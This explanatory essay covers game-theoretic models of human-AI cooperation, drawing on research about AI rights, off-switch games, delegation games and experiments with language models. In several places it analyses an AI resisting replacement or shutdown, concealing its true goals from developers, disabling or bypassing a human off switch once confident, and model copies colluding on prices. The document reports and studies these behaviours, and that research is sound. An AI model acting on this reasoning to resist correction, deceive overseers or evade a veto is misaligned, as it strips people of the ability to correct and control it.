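
Retaliation also depends on noticing the breach, and a person may not be able to tell whether an AI has passed on everything it knows. If the human detects each act of withholding with probability *p*, and never makes a false accusation, the condition under permanent retaliation becomes

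*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

This is 1/2 if the human notices every breach, as before. It rises to 0.8 if they notice one in four, and to 0.91 if they notice one in ten.

Cooperation can also break down if both players know which round is the last. Neither can retaliate after that round, so both withhold cooperation in it. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the last one, so they withhold cooperation there too, and so on back to the first round.

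Even when repetition makes the joint optimum an equilibrium, it leaves other equilibria in place. Permanent withholding is still an equilibrium. If the players are patient enough, they can also settle into an equilibrium in which the human always shares and the AI shares in three rounds out of four. The human then averages 1.5 and the AI 2.25. The human would like a better deal, but 1.5 is more than they would get by ending the relationship.

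### An attack that ends the game

The threat of retaliation doesn't deter an attack if the victim can't retaliate. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict of this kind between humanity and advanced AIs. These AIs have goals that partly conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and are roughly as capable as humans, so a fight would be risky for either side. Each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking might mean shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For the AIs, it means doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals.

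| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. A player gains 2,000 by attacking if the other side is peaceful and 1,000 if it isn't, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium, although mutual peace would give each side three times as much.

Salib and Goldstein attribute these payoffs to current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. If an AI shares 40 per cent of its developer's goals, the developer has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The old AI can't achieve anything once replaced, so it has a reason to resist, and the authorities would take the owner's side. A half-hearted attack invites a counterattack, so whichever side attacks has a reason to disable the other permanently.

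Punishing AIs for bad behaviour wouldn't change this, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it too fragile. In their model of this right, humans exploit the AI within legal limits and the AI obeys, which gives humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. This is an equilibrium, because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting back and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

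But the right transfers payoff from humans to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The payoff from a lone attack, which the two sides are dividing, must therefore exceed 4,000. If it were 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right could prevent the conflict. The peace also depends on humans exploiting the AI. If they stopped out of kindness, the AI would gain 2,000 by attacking them. And because the right reduces humans' payoff, the AI has reason to expect that they will eventually repeal it.

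### Small trades instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein recommend letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But they could enforce small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time, because either party could sue if the other didn't deliver. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue for damage, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

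In the model, each completed trade gives each side 3. Attacking a peaceful trading partner brings the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so trading beats attacking. Neither side has to care about the other or maximise a joint utility to keep trading.

This calculation values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would, in general, just increase the number of trades required. But with a discount factor of *d* per trade, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − *d*), which is above 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With *d* = 0.999, the endless series is worth 3,000, so no number of trades can reach 5,000.

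The patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 per trade means valuing a payoff a year away at about 80 per cent of the same payoff now. With one trade a week, the figure is 97 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of contracts, and if they are right, even quite impatient players might prefer to trade.

The gains also have to lie in the future. In the model, 5,000 is the attacker's total payoff, as though attacking wiped out all earlier profits. An attacker who could keep those profits would compare 5,000 only with the profits from future trade. If both sides knew when trade would end, attacking would eventually become the better choice. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

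Even then, trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If continued trade is worth *V* to each side, a player should trade only if the other is at least

1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

likely to do the same. At *V* = 5,001, just after trade becomes worthwhile, this is 99.9 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent at 6,000 and to 10 per cent at 14,000. Salib and Goldstein see this as a further reason to change the law. By granting the rights, humans would signal that they intend to trade, and each honoured contract would add to the trust between the two sides.

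The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from trade between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies suggest that commerce can change how groups treat each other, but neither involved a group whose abilities might soon far exceed the other's.

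### If the AI becomes much stronger

Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme would fail with an AI so powerful that it could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human labour. They argue that an AI could become very powerful before reaching that point.

Part of their argument is that war is wasteful. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more. The same reasoning applies to unequal opponents, but the terms get worse for the weaker one. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from war and humans 4 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but it would leave humans with between 4 and 24 per cent.

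The other part is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers, if that freed scarce computing power for something it valued more. This depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy, so an AI short of energy would have a reason to do the work itself and take the energy people were using.

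An AI that is growing stronger creates a commitment problem before it is strong. Humans who have an even chance of winning a war today, but expect a 5 per cent chance later, may want to fight now. In the example, war today is worth 40 per cent of current resources to them, while peace may later leave them with 4 per cent of the resources that exist then. Waiting would be worthwhile only if total resources grew at least tenfold. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade makes the total grow, whereas a right not to be deleted only divides it. This helps, but the total has to grow faster than the humans' share falls.

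The rights could speed up the shift in power, because an AI could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that their model predicts conflict without the rights anyway, so at worst the rights would delay it. They accept that delay could be harmful if it turned a war that humans might have won into one they would certainly lose. They would therefore deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private, and would fine them for seeking power. The size of a fine would depend on how much the breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. Punishment could deter an AI that owns property, because it would have something to lose.

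All of this assumes the original matrix is roughly right. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a stag hunt or a game of chicken might fit better, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. Suppose people and AIs already depend on each other so heavily that a lone attacker would get only 2,500 instead of 5,000. Peace, at 3,000, would then be an equilibrium without any new rights. But this requires both sides to be dependent. If a lone attack still brought the AI 5,000, it would attack regardless of what humans did, and humans would do best to attack too.

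The model also treats humanity as one player, but a single company would normally decide whether to shut down an AI. As Salib and Goldstein point out, that company would get most of the benefit while everyone shared the risk of retaliation. A company could therefore have a reason to attack even if humanity as a whole did not.

### An AI that could hide its goals

Trade between parties with openly different goals is of little use if people don't know that the AI's goals differ from theirs. Cano, in *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, argues that current training gives an AI a reason to conceal the difference. Training rewards behaviour that people approve of, but may leave the AI with an internal goal its developers didn't intend. If revealing that goal would lead to deletion or retraining, the AI does better by behaving well while people are watching.

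Cano proposes a "contract" in the loose sense of a set of incentives under which the AI expects to gain at least as much from cooperating as from deceiving. If an AI reported a risky tendency, developers would first restrict and test it instead of deleting or retraining it at once. They would also reward it for admitting uncertainty, and count it as a success when the AI disclosed a conflicting goal.

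The better developers are at detecting deception, the less lenient they need to be with an AI that discloses its goal. Suppose the AI gets 1 if it hides its goal successfully and 0 if it is caught, which happens with probability *q*. Hiding has an expected payoff of 1 − *q*, so disclosure must leave the AI with at least that much. If developers catch 40 per cent of hidden goals, an honest AI must keep 60 per cent of what successful deception would have brought, but only 10 per cent if they catch 90 per cent.

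The AI's goal might be harmful, and developers can hardly promise to let an AI achieve 60 per cent of a harmful goal. Cano answers that the AI would pursue its goal only within limits that people set, and that the proposal is a criterion for designing systems, not a complete technical solution. This could work for a goal such as finding prime numbers, but it offers nothing to an AI whose goal can't be pursued safely at all, which is the kind of AI that developers most need to identify.

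Developers also have a commitment problem. Once the AI has confessed, they may do better to retrain it, whatever they promised, and the AI can't retaliate if it no longer exists in the same form. But a developer that expects to build more systems has some reason to keep its word if later systems can learn how it treated earlier ones.

### How people and machines have played

These arguments assume players who respond to incentives, and experimental results are more mixed. For a long time, researchers could hardly test people against learning algorithms in repeated games because most algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of rounds to learn anything useful. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) studied S++, one of the first algorithms that was fast enough. It chooses among ready-made equilibrium strategies, some designed to lead the other player towards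 a particular outcome and others to follow.

Fifty-eight people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four games. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and participants knew neither the length nor whether they faced a person or a program. Their pay depended on their scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 0.6 if both cooperated and 0.2 if both defected, while a lone defector got 1 and the other player 0. With those payoffs, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation if *d* is at least (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2), which is 1/2, as in the sharing game.

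Many pairs of people still failed to settle on a compromise that would have benefited both. Two copies of S++ did better. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, S++ was the only one of eight algorithms to reach mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. An older algorithm, which predicted the other player's next move from the last round and chose the best response to it, quickly learned to defect against a copy of itself.

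With human partners, S++ scored about as well overall as people did, and the older algorithm scored lower. But this comparison uses each player's own score, so it doesn't show whether S++ was as good a partner as a person. When two copies of S++ played chicken, each used a bullying strategy in the early rounds, and they sometimes took more than 50 rounds to reach a fair compromise.

In 2018, Crandall and other researchers reported that a successor to S++, which could exchange simple messages with its partner, cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. But across nine experiments reported in 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that people were more willing to exploit an AI's cooperation than a human's, even though they expected both to be equally cooperative. An AI that always cooperates may therefore get less in return than a person who does the same.

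Language models often play generously. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The researchers had the model play 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, then looked for the utility function that best fitted its choices.

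In the standard model of this kind, a player's utility is

own payoff − *α* × (amount behind the other player) − *β* × (amount ahead of the other player).

Economists call *α* envy and *β* guilt. GPT-4o's *α* was close to the human benchmark, at 0.18 against 0.16, but its *β* was nearly three times as high as the benchmark, at 0.67 against 0.24.

That difference would change a player's choice in the sharing game. A player who withholds from a partner who shares gets 3, which is 3 more than the partner gets. With GPT-4o's level of guilt, this outcome is worth 3 − 0.67 × 3, or 0.99, which is less than the 2 from sharing. With the average human's level of guilt, it is worth 2.28, so on this measure alone the average person would withhold. Sharing with a partner who shares is the better choice when *β* is above 1/3. But guilt gives no reason to share with a partner who withholds, because the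 sharer ends up behind. The sharing game would therefore be a stag hunt for two players with GPT-4o's estimated utility.

GPT-4o probably does not follow such a function, because its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Its choices also had little to do with what it said it expected the other player to do. Chen and colleagues call such models "nice but naïve". An AI that shares regardless of the payoffs won't withhold for its own gain, but repeated cooperation also requires it to stop sharing when a partner takes advantage. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although the researchers found similar patterns in other leading models of the time.

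Telling the model to be selfish or principled made only a modest difference. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples worked better. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and another also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Both responded to payoffs more consistently, and their choices matched their predictions about the other player.

Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated games with each other and with people. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can do well by looking after its own payoff, but poorly when the players had to coordinate, for instance by alternating between the outcomes each preferred. GPT-4 coordinated better with people when the researchers prompted it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

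Cooperation between AIs can also harm others. Chen and colleagues simulated a market in which two copies of GPT-4o set prices as rival sellers. The monopoly price is the joint optimum for the two sellers, but their customers pay more than they would under competition. When instructed not to undermine profits, the copies drifted up to the monopoly price and sometimes beyond it, without communicating. The self-interested version settled at the monopoly price. The version trained to consider what would happen if everyone did the same resisted stable collusion, and moved towards competitive prices when encouraged to explore.

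## What limits do joint-objective frameworks place on the AI, and what do they cost?

An AI that maximises the total payoff will sacrifice the human whenever someone else gains more than the human loses. A designer can restrict it with a hard constraint, so that it maximises the total only while keeping the human's payoff above a floor. The designer can instead set a strict priority order, in which the AI raises the human's payoff as far as it can and uses its own payoff only to break ties. The designer can also give the human a veto over the AI's proposals.

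### A floor and a priority order in the sharing game

Suppose the two players in the sharing game can follow a joint plan, in which the human shares with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*. Because sharing costs 1 and brings the other side 2,

human's payoff = 1 − *h* + 2*a*

total = 2 + *h* + *a*.

Setting a floor of 1 on the human's payoff, equal to the Nash equilibrium payoff, changes nothing because the human already gets 2 when both share. With a floor of 2.5, the AI still always shares, but the human shares only half the time. The AI's payoff then falls from 2 to 1, and the total falls from 4 to 3.5. Above 2, each increase in the floor lowers the AI's payoff by twice as much.

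A floor is more useful if the joint utility has the wrong weights. Suppose it counts the AI's payoff three times. Joint utility is then highest when the human shares and the AI withholds. This scores 9, compared with 8 for mutual sharing, but leaves the human with 0. With a floor of 1, the AI has to share half the time, so the human gets 1 and the AI gets 2.5. The floor prevents the worst result, but the human gets no more than the floor, so a designer who doesn't trust the weights has to choose it carefully.

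Under the priority order, the human withholds and the AI shares, because this gives the human 3, their highest possible payoff. No other outcome gives the human 3, so the AI's payoff, which is used only to break ties, doesn't affect the choice. The AI gets 0 and the total is 3. Compared with mutual sharing, the human gains 1 and the AI loses 2.

This is also the outcome of an assistance game, in which the AI has no payoff of its own. The two approaches differ only when several outcomes are equally good for the human, which is rare if payoffs can take any value. The priority order also allows any loss to the AI for any gain to the human, however small. If the AI is acting for a second person, that person could lose 1,000 units of payoff so that the first gains 0.001.

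With equal weights, the AI always shares in this game, whether or not either rule applies. The rules differ only in what the human should do.

### A veto that the AI can bypass

If the human has a veto, the designer doesn't have to choose a floor or measure the human's utility, but the veto works only if the AI leaves it in place. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when it would. In the game, an AI is trying to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know how good a particular action would be for the human. It can act immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

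Suppose the action is worth +4 or −2 to the human, with equal chance. Acting at once is worth

½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1.

If the AI waits, a human who never errs allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the AI then learns something from the human's decision.

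Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

½ × 4(1 − *e*) + ½ × (−2)*e* = 2 − 3*e*.

Waiting beats acting at once only if *e* is below 1/3. If the human decides by coin toss, waiting is worth 0.5, because the human's use of the off switch then gives the AI no information.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that covers any belief the AI might have and allows different error rates for good and bad actions. It represents a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. The AI then doesn't know whether it is in a common-payoff game or a zero-sum game.

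In the example, suppose the human wrongly stops a good action with probability *s* and wrongly allows a bad one with probability *w*. Waiting is then worth 2 − 2*s* − *w*, so wrongly stopping good actions lowers its value twice as much as wrongly allowing bad ones at the same rate. Waiting is worth 1, the same as acting at once, if the human stops every bad action but also half of the good ones, or if the human approves everything.

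The AI also has less reason to wait as it grows more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability *q*, waiting beats acting at once only if

*q* < (1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*).

If the human errs 5 per cent of the time, the AI stops deferring once it is about 90 per cent sure. If it is completely sure, it has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the human is sometimes right. They write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a wrongly confident AI to bypass a competent adult.

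Designers can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything. In simulations where customers gave the AI noisy signals of what they wanted, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the signals justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The model also makes the human's decision the AI's only source of information about the human's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI with other sources might disable the off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

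### When the AI gains from acting

Neither paper gives the AI a payoff of its own. The following extension is only an illustration and comes from neither of them. Suppose the AI gets a private benefit *b* whenever the action happens, and the joint utility counts this benefit along with the human's payoff. Acting at once is then worth 1 + *b*. If the AI waits, the action happens half the time, whatever the error rate, because

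½(1 − *e*) + ½*e* = ½.

Waiting is therefore worth 2 − 3*e* + *b*/2, and the AI stops deferring once *b* exceeds 2 − 6*e*. If the human never errs, the threshold is 2, the point at which even the bad action raises the total. The threshold falls to 1.4 at an error rate of 10 per cent and to 0.8 at 20 per cent.

If *b* is 3 and the error rate is 10 per cent, the options look like this:

| AI's choice | Human's average payoff | AI's average benefit | Total | Chance that the human gets −2 |
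|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| Wait | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5% |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With no restriction, the AI acts at once. It still does so if the human's average payoff must be at least 1. If the human's payoff must be at least 0 in every outcome, the AI can neither act nor wait, because either could leave the human with −2. It then has to switch itself off, and neither player gains anything.

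The priority order and a veto that the AI can't bypass both make the AI wait, which gives the human 0.7 more and lowers the total by 0.8. But if the human's error rate were above 1/3, an AI following the priority order would act at once, because that order puts the human's utility first. The veto puts the human's decision first, so the AI would still have to wait and the human would be worse off.

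In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove that if an AI gains by acting without asking the human, the human is no worse off. The proof assumes, among other things, that both players' values follow a shared potential. This is a single function that, whenever only one player changes strategy, changes by exactly as much as that player's own value.

### Ranking who decides before what they gain

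*An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) proposes "Neo-Game Theory", in which the human and the AI form a coalition. Each proposes an action, but only one proposal goes ahead. The coalition's ordered utility ranks outcomes first by their "execution regime", which determines who acts, and compares utilities only within the same regime. This resembles the priority order, but it doesn't put the human's utility first. When the AI acts, the coalition's reward is the AI's utility.

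The regime depends on how far the two players' policies diverge. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each player has chosen each action in the current situation. If *P* and *Q* are those two sets of frequencies, and *S* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is, then

*D* = *S*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½*S*(*P*) − ½*S*(*Q*).

*D* is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the players never choose the same action. The AI acts if *D* is at or below a lower threshold, and the human acts if *D* is at or above an upper threshold. Between the thresholds, the simulation picks the human to act with probability *D*.

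The choice of thresholds strongly affects what counts as agreement. Suppose the human chooses one of two actions 90 per cent of the time and the AI chooses it 30 per cent of the time. *D* is then about 0.30. With a lower threshold of 0.35, one of the values that Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó tested, the AI would act by itself, even though it usually prefers the action the human rarely chooses. *D* also does not measure how much is at stake.

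Alternating control can leave the pair without a consistent joint utility. Suppose the human ranks three options A, B, C and the AI ranks them C, B, A. If the human decides between A and B and between B and C, but the AI decides between C and A, the pair prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so assigning one number to each option cannot represent its choices.

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó illustrate the difference from standard theory with this game, in which the human's payoff comes first:

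| | AI: A | AI: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: A** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Human: B** | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose B, which is also the outcome if the human moves first. The unweighted total is 4 whether both choose A or both choose B, so maximising it doesn't favour either outcome. A floor of 2 for the human, or the priority order, would select A. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó argue that their delegation rule need not lead to the equilibrium, but they don't calculate where it would lead.

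The experiments cover only one version of the framework, "Human arbitration", in which the human acts whenever the two policies are far apart. They used a simulated human, two situations and two actions. After 200 steps the policies usually still differed, but by 15,000 steps they matched in most runs.

Much of this convergence is expected from the learning rule. After every step, the AI becomes more likely to propose whichever action was taken, and the human does the same when their policies are already close. In the published pseudocode, neither player's utility affects what they propose, so convergence doesn't show that the human is better off. The "AI-control" and "Negotiation" versions, and systematic comparisons with Nash and Stackelberg equilibria, are still future work.

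### Steering towards the equilibrium that the human prefers

Some games have several equilibria, one of which the human prefers. A designer can then steer play towards it by fixing the AI's strategy in advance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games*, give the example of a household robot that can either cook or help take out the trash. Their description implies these payoffs, with the human's first:

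| | Robot helps | Robot cooks |
|---|---|---|
| **Human works with the robot** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Human hires outside help** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which the human and the robot work together and another in which they don't. If the designer fixes the robot's strategy so that it always helps, and the human knows this, the human's best response is to join in.

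A structural causal game represents a game as a diagram whose arrows show what influences each player's strategy and how the strategies lead to an outcome. Liu and colleagues fix the AI's strategy, which cuts the arrows leading into that strategy, and call this a pre-policy intervention. They measure the intervention's effect as the change in the probability of the outcome the human wants. Their algorithm searches for a good pre-policy by trying one, letting the other players learn their best responses, estimating the probability of the desired outcome, and adjusting the pre-policy.

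The search can be difficult because a small change in one player's strategy can cause a sudden change in another's. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player commits to choosing rock slightly less than a third of the time, the other should stop playing paper altogether.

The method doesn't aim for the highest total. In the sharing game, it would give the human 3 and the AI 0, the same outcome as the priority order. The same issue arises in a bargaining test between two language models, a buyer standing in for the human and a seller. The pre-policy lowered the average price from 46 to about 40, close to the seller's cost. The price of a completed sale only divides the gain between the two sides, so nearly all of the buyer's benefit came out of the seller's profit.

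In another test, a chatbot tried to lure a user into saying "banana", a harmless stand-in for personal information, while the user's own AI assistant tried to get useful answers from the chatbot. GPT-4 gave the answers an average score of 4.1 with no pre-policy, 7.3 with a learned pre-policy and 7.4 with one written by a person, so the learned instruction was good but no better than the handwritten one. No real users took part in these tests. The algorithm also requires knowing how the other players will respond, and Liu and colleagues say that scaling it up is still a challenge.

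### When each person has their own AI

An AI that serves its user perfectly can still produce a bad result if it has to deal with other people's AIs. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* studies games in which each person, or principal, hands all decisions to one AI. It separates failures of control, where an AI doesn't serve its principal, from failures of cooperation, where the AIs don't work well together. Either kind of failure can come from conflicting preferences (alignment) or from a lack of skill (capability).

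In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. Without congestion, a car's payoff is 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. This is a failure of cooperation, because taking different roads would raise the average payoff to 4. It is also a failure of control if a passenger would have preferred the beachfront.

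Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, the principals can lose almost everything that was at stake. In one prisoner's dilemma, each principal gets 0.99 if both AIs cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one AI defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Two perfectly loyal AIs both defect, so each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99.

Perfect control and perfect cooperation together guarantee an outcome that is Pareto efficient for the principals, but not the highest total utility. Suppose two loyal AIs play the sharing game for two people and agree to maximise the sum of their own utilities, but one developer has multiplied their AI's utilities by 3. This doesn't change that AI's preferences, but the sum is now highest when only the other AI shares, so the people get 0 and 3 instead of 2 each. To guarantee the highest total for the principals, the AIs' utilities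 must also be in the same proportion as their principals'.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below its best possible value. In simplified notation, the loss is at most

*M* + *r*(*E* + (1 − *C*)*G*) + *R*.

*M* measures how far the AIs' preferences differ from their principals', and *E* is what the AIs lose through individual mistakes. *G* is the gap between their best outcome and their worst equilibrium, and *C* is their collective capability, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect cooperation). The factor *r* converts the AIs' utilities to the principals' scale, and *R* allows for mismatched scales.

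If two loyal AIs with correctly scaled utilities play the sharing game without mistakes, *M*, *E* and *R* are 0 and *r* is 1. The best average is 2 and the equilibrium average is 1, so *G* is 1 and the loss is at most 1 − *C*. If the AIs can't cooperate at all, *C* is 0 and this limit is 1, which equals the principals' actual loss.

The conflict between the principals sets a separate bound. In the sharing game, either principal could get 3, but not both at once, so even with perfect cooperation their average payoff is 1 less than 3. The closer the players' preferences are, the smaller this gap can be.

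Sourbut and colleagues tested the bounds on randomly generated games. The principals' average payoff rose with all four measures. In the small games they highlight, it rose more with alignment than with capability. The bounds were looser in larger games, so they are less useful there for estimating how much the principals would lose. The model assumes that only the AIs act, so it doesn't cover a person who plays alongside an AI or one who can switch it off.

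## How can a human's utility and an AI's utility be added?

The totals for the sharing game treat 1 unit of payoff for the human as equal to 1 unit for the AI. Neither player's behaviour can show whether this is right. A designer who wants a joint utility can pick a common scale and add the payoffs, or use a rule that gives the same answer on any scale. The most common such rule multiplies the players' gains, and researchers have trained a language model on a version of it.

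### What a utility function leaves open

Economists usually measure utility with gambles, a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The human's worst outcome in the sharing game can be set at 0 and their best at 3. If the human is indifferent between mutual sharing and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst, then mutual sharing has a utility of 2.

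The method determines the 2, but the 0 and the 3 were arbitrary. Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining Problem* that if a function *u* describes someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly have different zero points and units. Likewise, if developers multiply every reward in an AI's training objective by 100, its best policy stays the same, so large rewards don't show that an AI wants something badly.

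Suppose someone multiplies all the AI's payoffs in the sharing game by *k*. Withholding is still the best response for both players, so the equilibrium never moves. The totals do:

| Outcome | Total | *k* = 1/4 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2 + 2*k* | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Only the human shares | 3*k* | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |
| Only the AI shares | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both withhold | 1 + *k* | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |

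Mutual sharing gives the highest total only when *k* is between 1/2 and 2. If *k* is above 2, the total is highest when the human shares and the AI withholds, which leaves the human with 0. If *k* is below 1/2, it is highest when the AI shares and the human withholds. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs would not change which outcome has the highest total, because it raises every total by the same amount.

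### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities at all comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem starts from a ranking of gambles for each individual and an overall ranking of the same gambles. It makes three assumptions:

- Each individual's ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
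- The overall ranking obeys them too.
- If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto condition.)

It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For two players,

*W* = *au*_H + *bu*_A + *c*,

where *a* and *b* are positive.

The proof first shows that *W* can depend only on the two players' expected utilities. If each player gets the same expected utility from two gambles, both players are indifferent between them, so the gambles must also be tied in the overall ranking. All three rankings also obey expected utility theory, so the value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their values, both for each player and for *W*. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

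The sharing game shows how much this rules out. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads, only the human shares. Tails, only the AI shares.
- Heads, both share. Tails, both withhold.

Each player expects 1.5 from either toss, so the theorem requires *W* to rate the tosses equally. Any weighted sum meets this requirement because it rates both at 1.5(*a* + *b*) plus the constant. A joint utility that multiplied the two payoffs would rate the first toss at 0 and the second at 2.5.

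Someone who cares about equality might well prefer the second toss, because it always leaves the players level, whereas the first always leaves one with 3 and the other with nothing. That is a reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves attributes another reason to Mongin and d'Aspremont, which is that people are the authority on their own tastes but not on the facts. Suppose the human and the AI bet 1 unit on whether a report contains an error, and each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each expects to gain 0.8, so both favour the bet, although it can only move 1 unit from one to the other.

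### Where the weights come from

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine *a* and *b*. The overall ranking can also be written as an unweighted sum if each player's utility function is suitably scaled, but choosing the scales is the same as choosing the weights. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. In the sharing game, the theorem rules out only mutual withholding as the joint optimum, so any of the other three outcomes could be optimal.

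One way to choose the weights is to rescale each player's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. This cancels any *k*, and in the sharing game it makes mutual sharing the joint optimum. But the result depends on outcomes that neither player would choose. Suppose the game had a fifth outcome, a crash that gave the human 0 and the AI −6. The AI's payoffs would then run from −6 to 3, so each unit of them would count for a third as much as before. Mutual sharing would score 2/3 + 8/9, or 1.56, while the outcome in which only the AI shares would score 1 + 6/9, or 1.67, and become the new joint optimum.

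In Harsanyi's other theorem, from 1953, an observer has an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society. Equal chances of being the human or the AI don't settle how to weight their utilities, because they don't supply the missing comparison between the two. The observer still has to decide whether getting 3 as the AI is as good as getting 3 as the human.

People often compare each other's utility, for instance when they give a bus seat to the passenger who seems to need it most. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends these comparisons against the many economists who reject them, drawing on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If one person gains ten increments and another gains five, the first gain is twice as large. In principle, the increment is a common unit for comparing two people's utility, but it can be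 used for an AI only if the AI can be happy.

### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Amartya Sen made a different objection, that utilities derived from gambles show how someone chooses under risk, while a utilitarian wants to add up how well people's lives go. The two measures rank outcomes the same way, but the sizes of the gaps between outcomes may differ.

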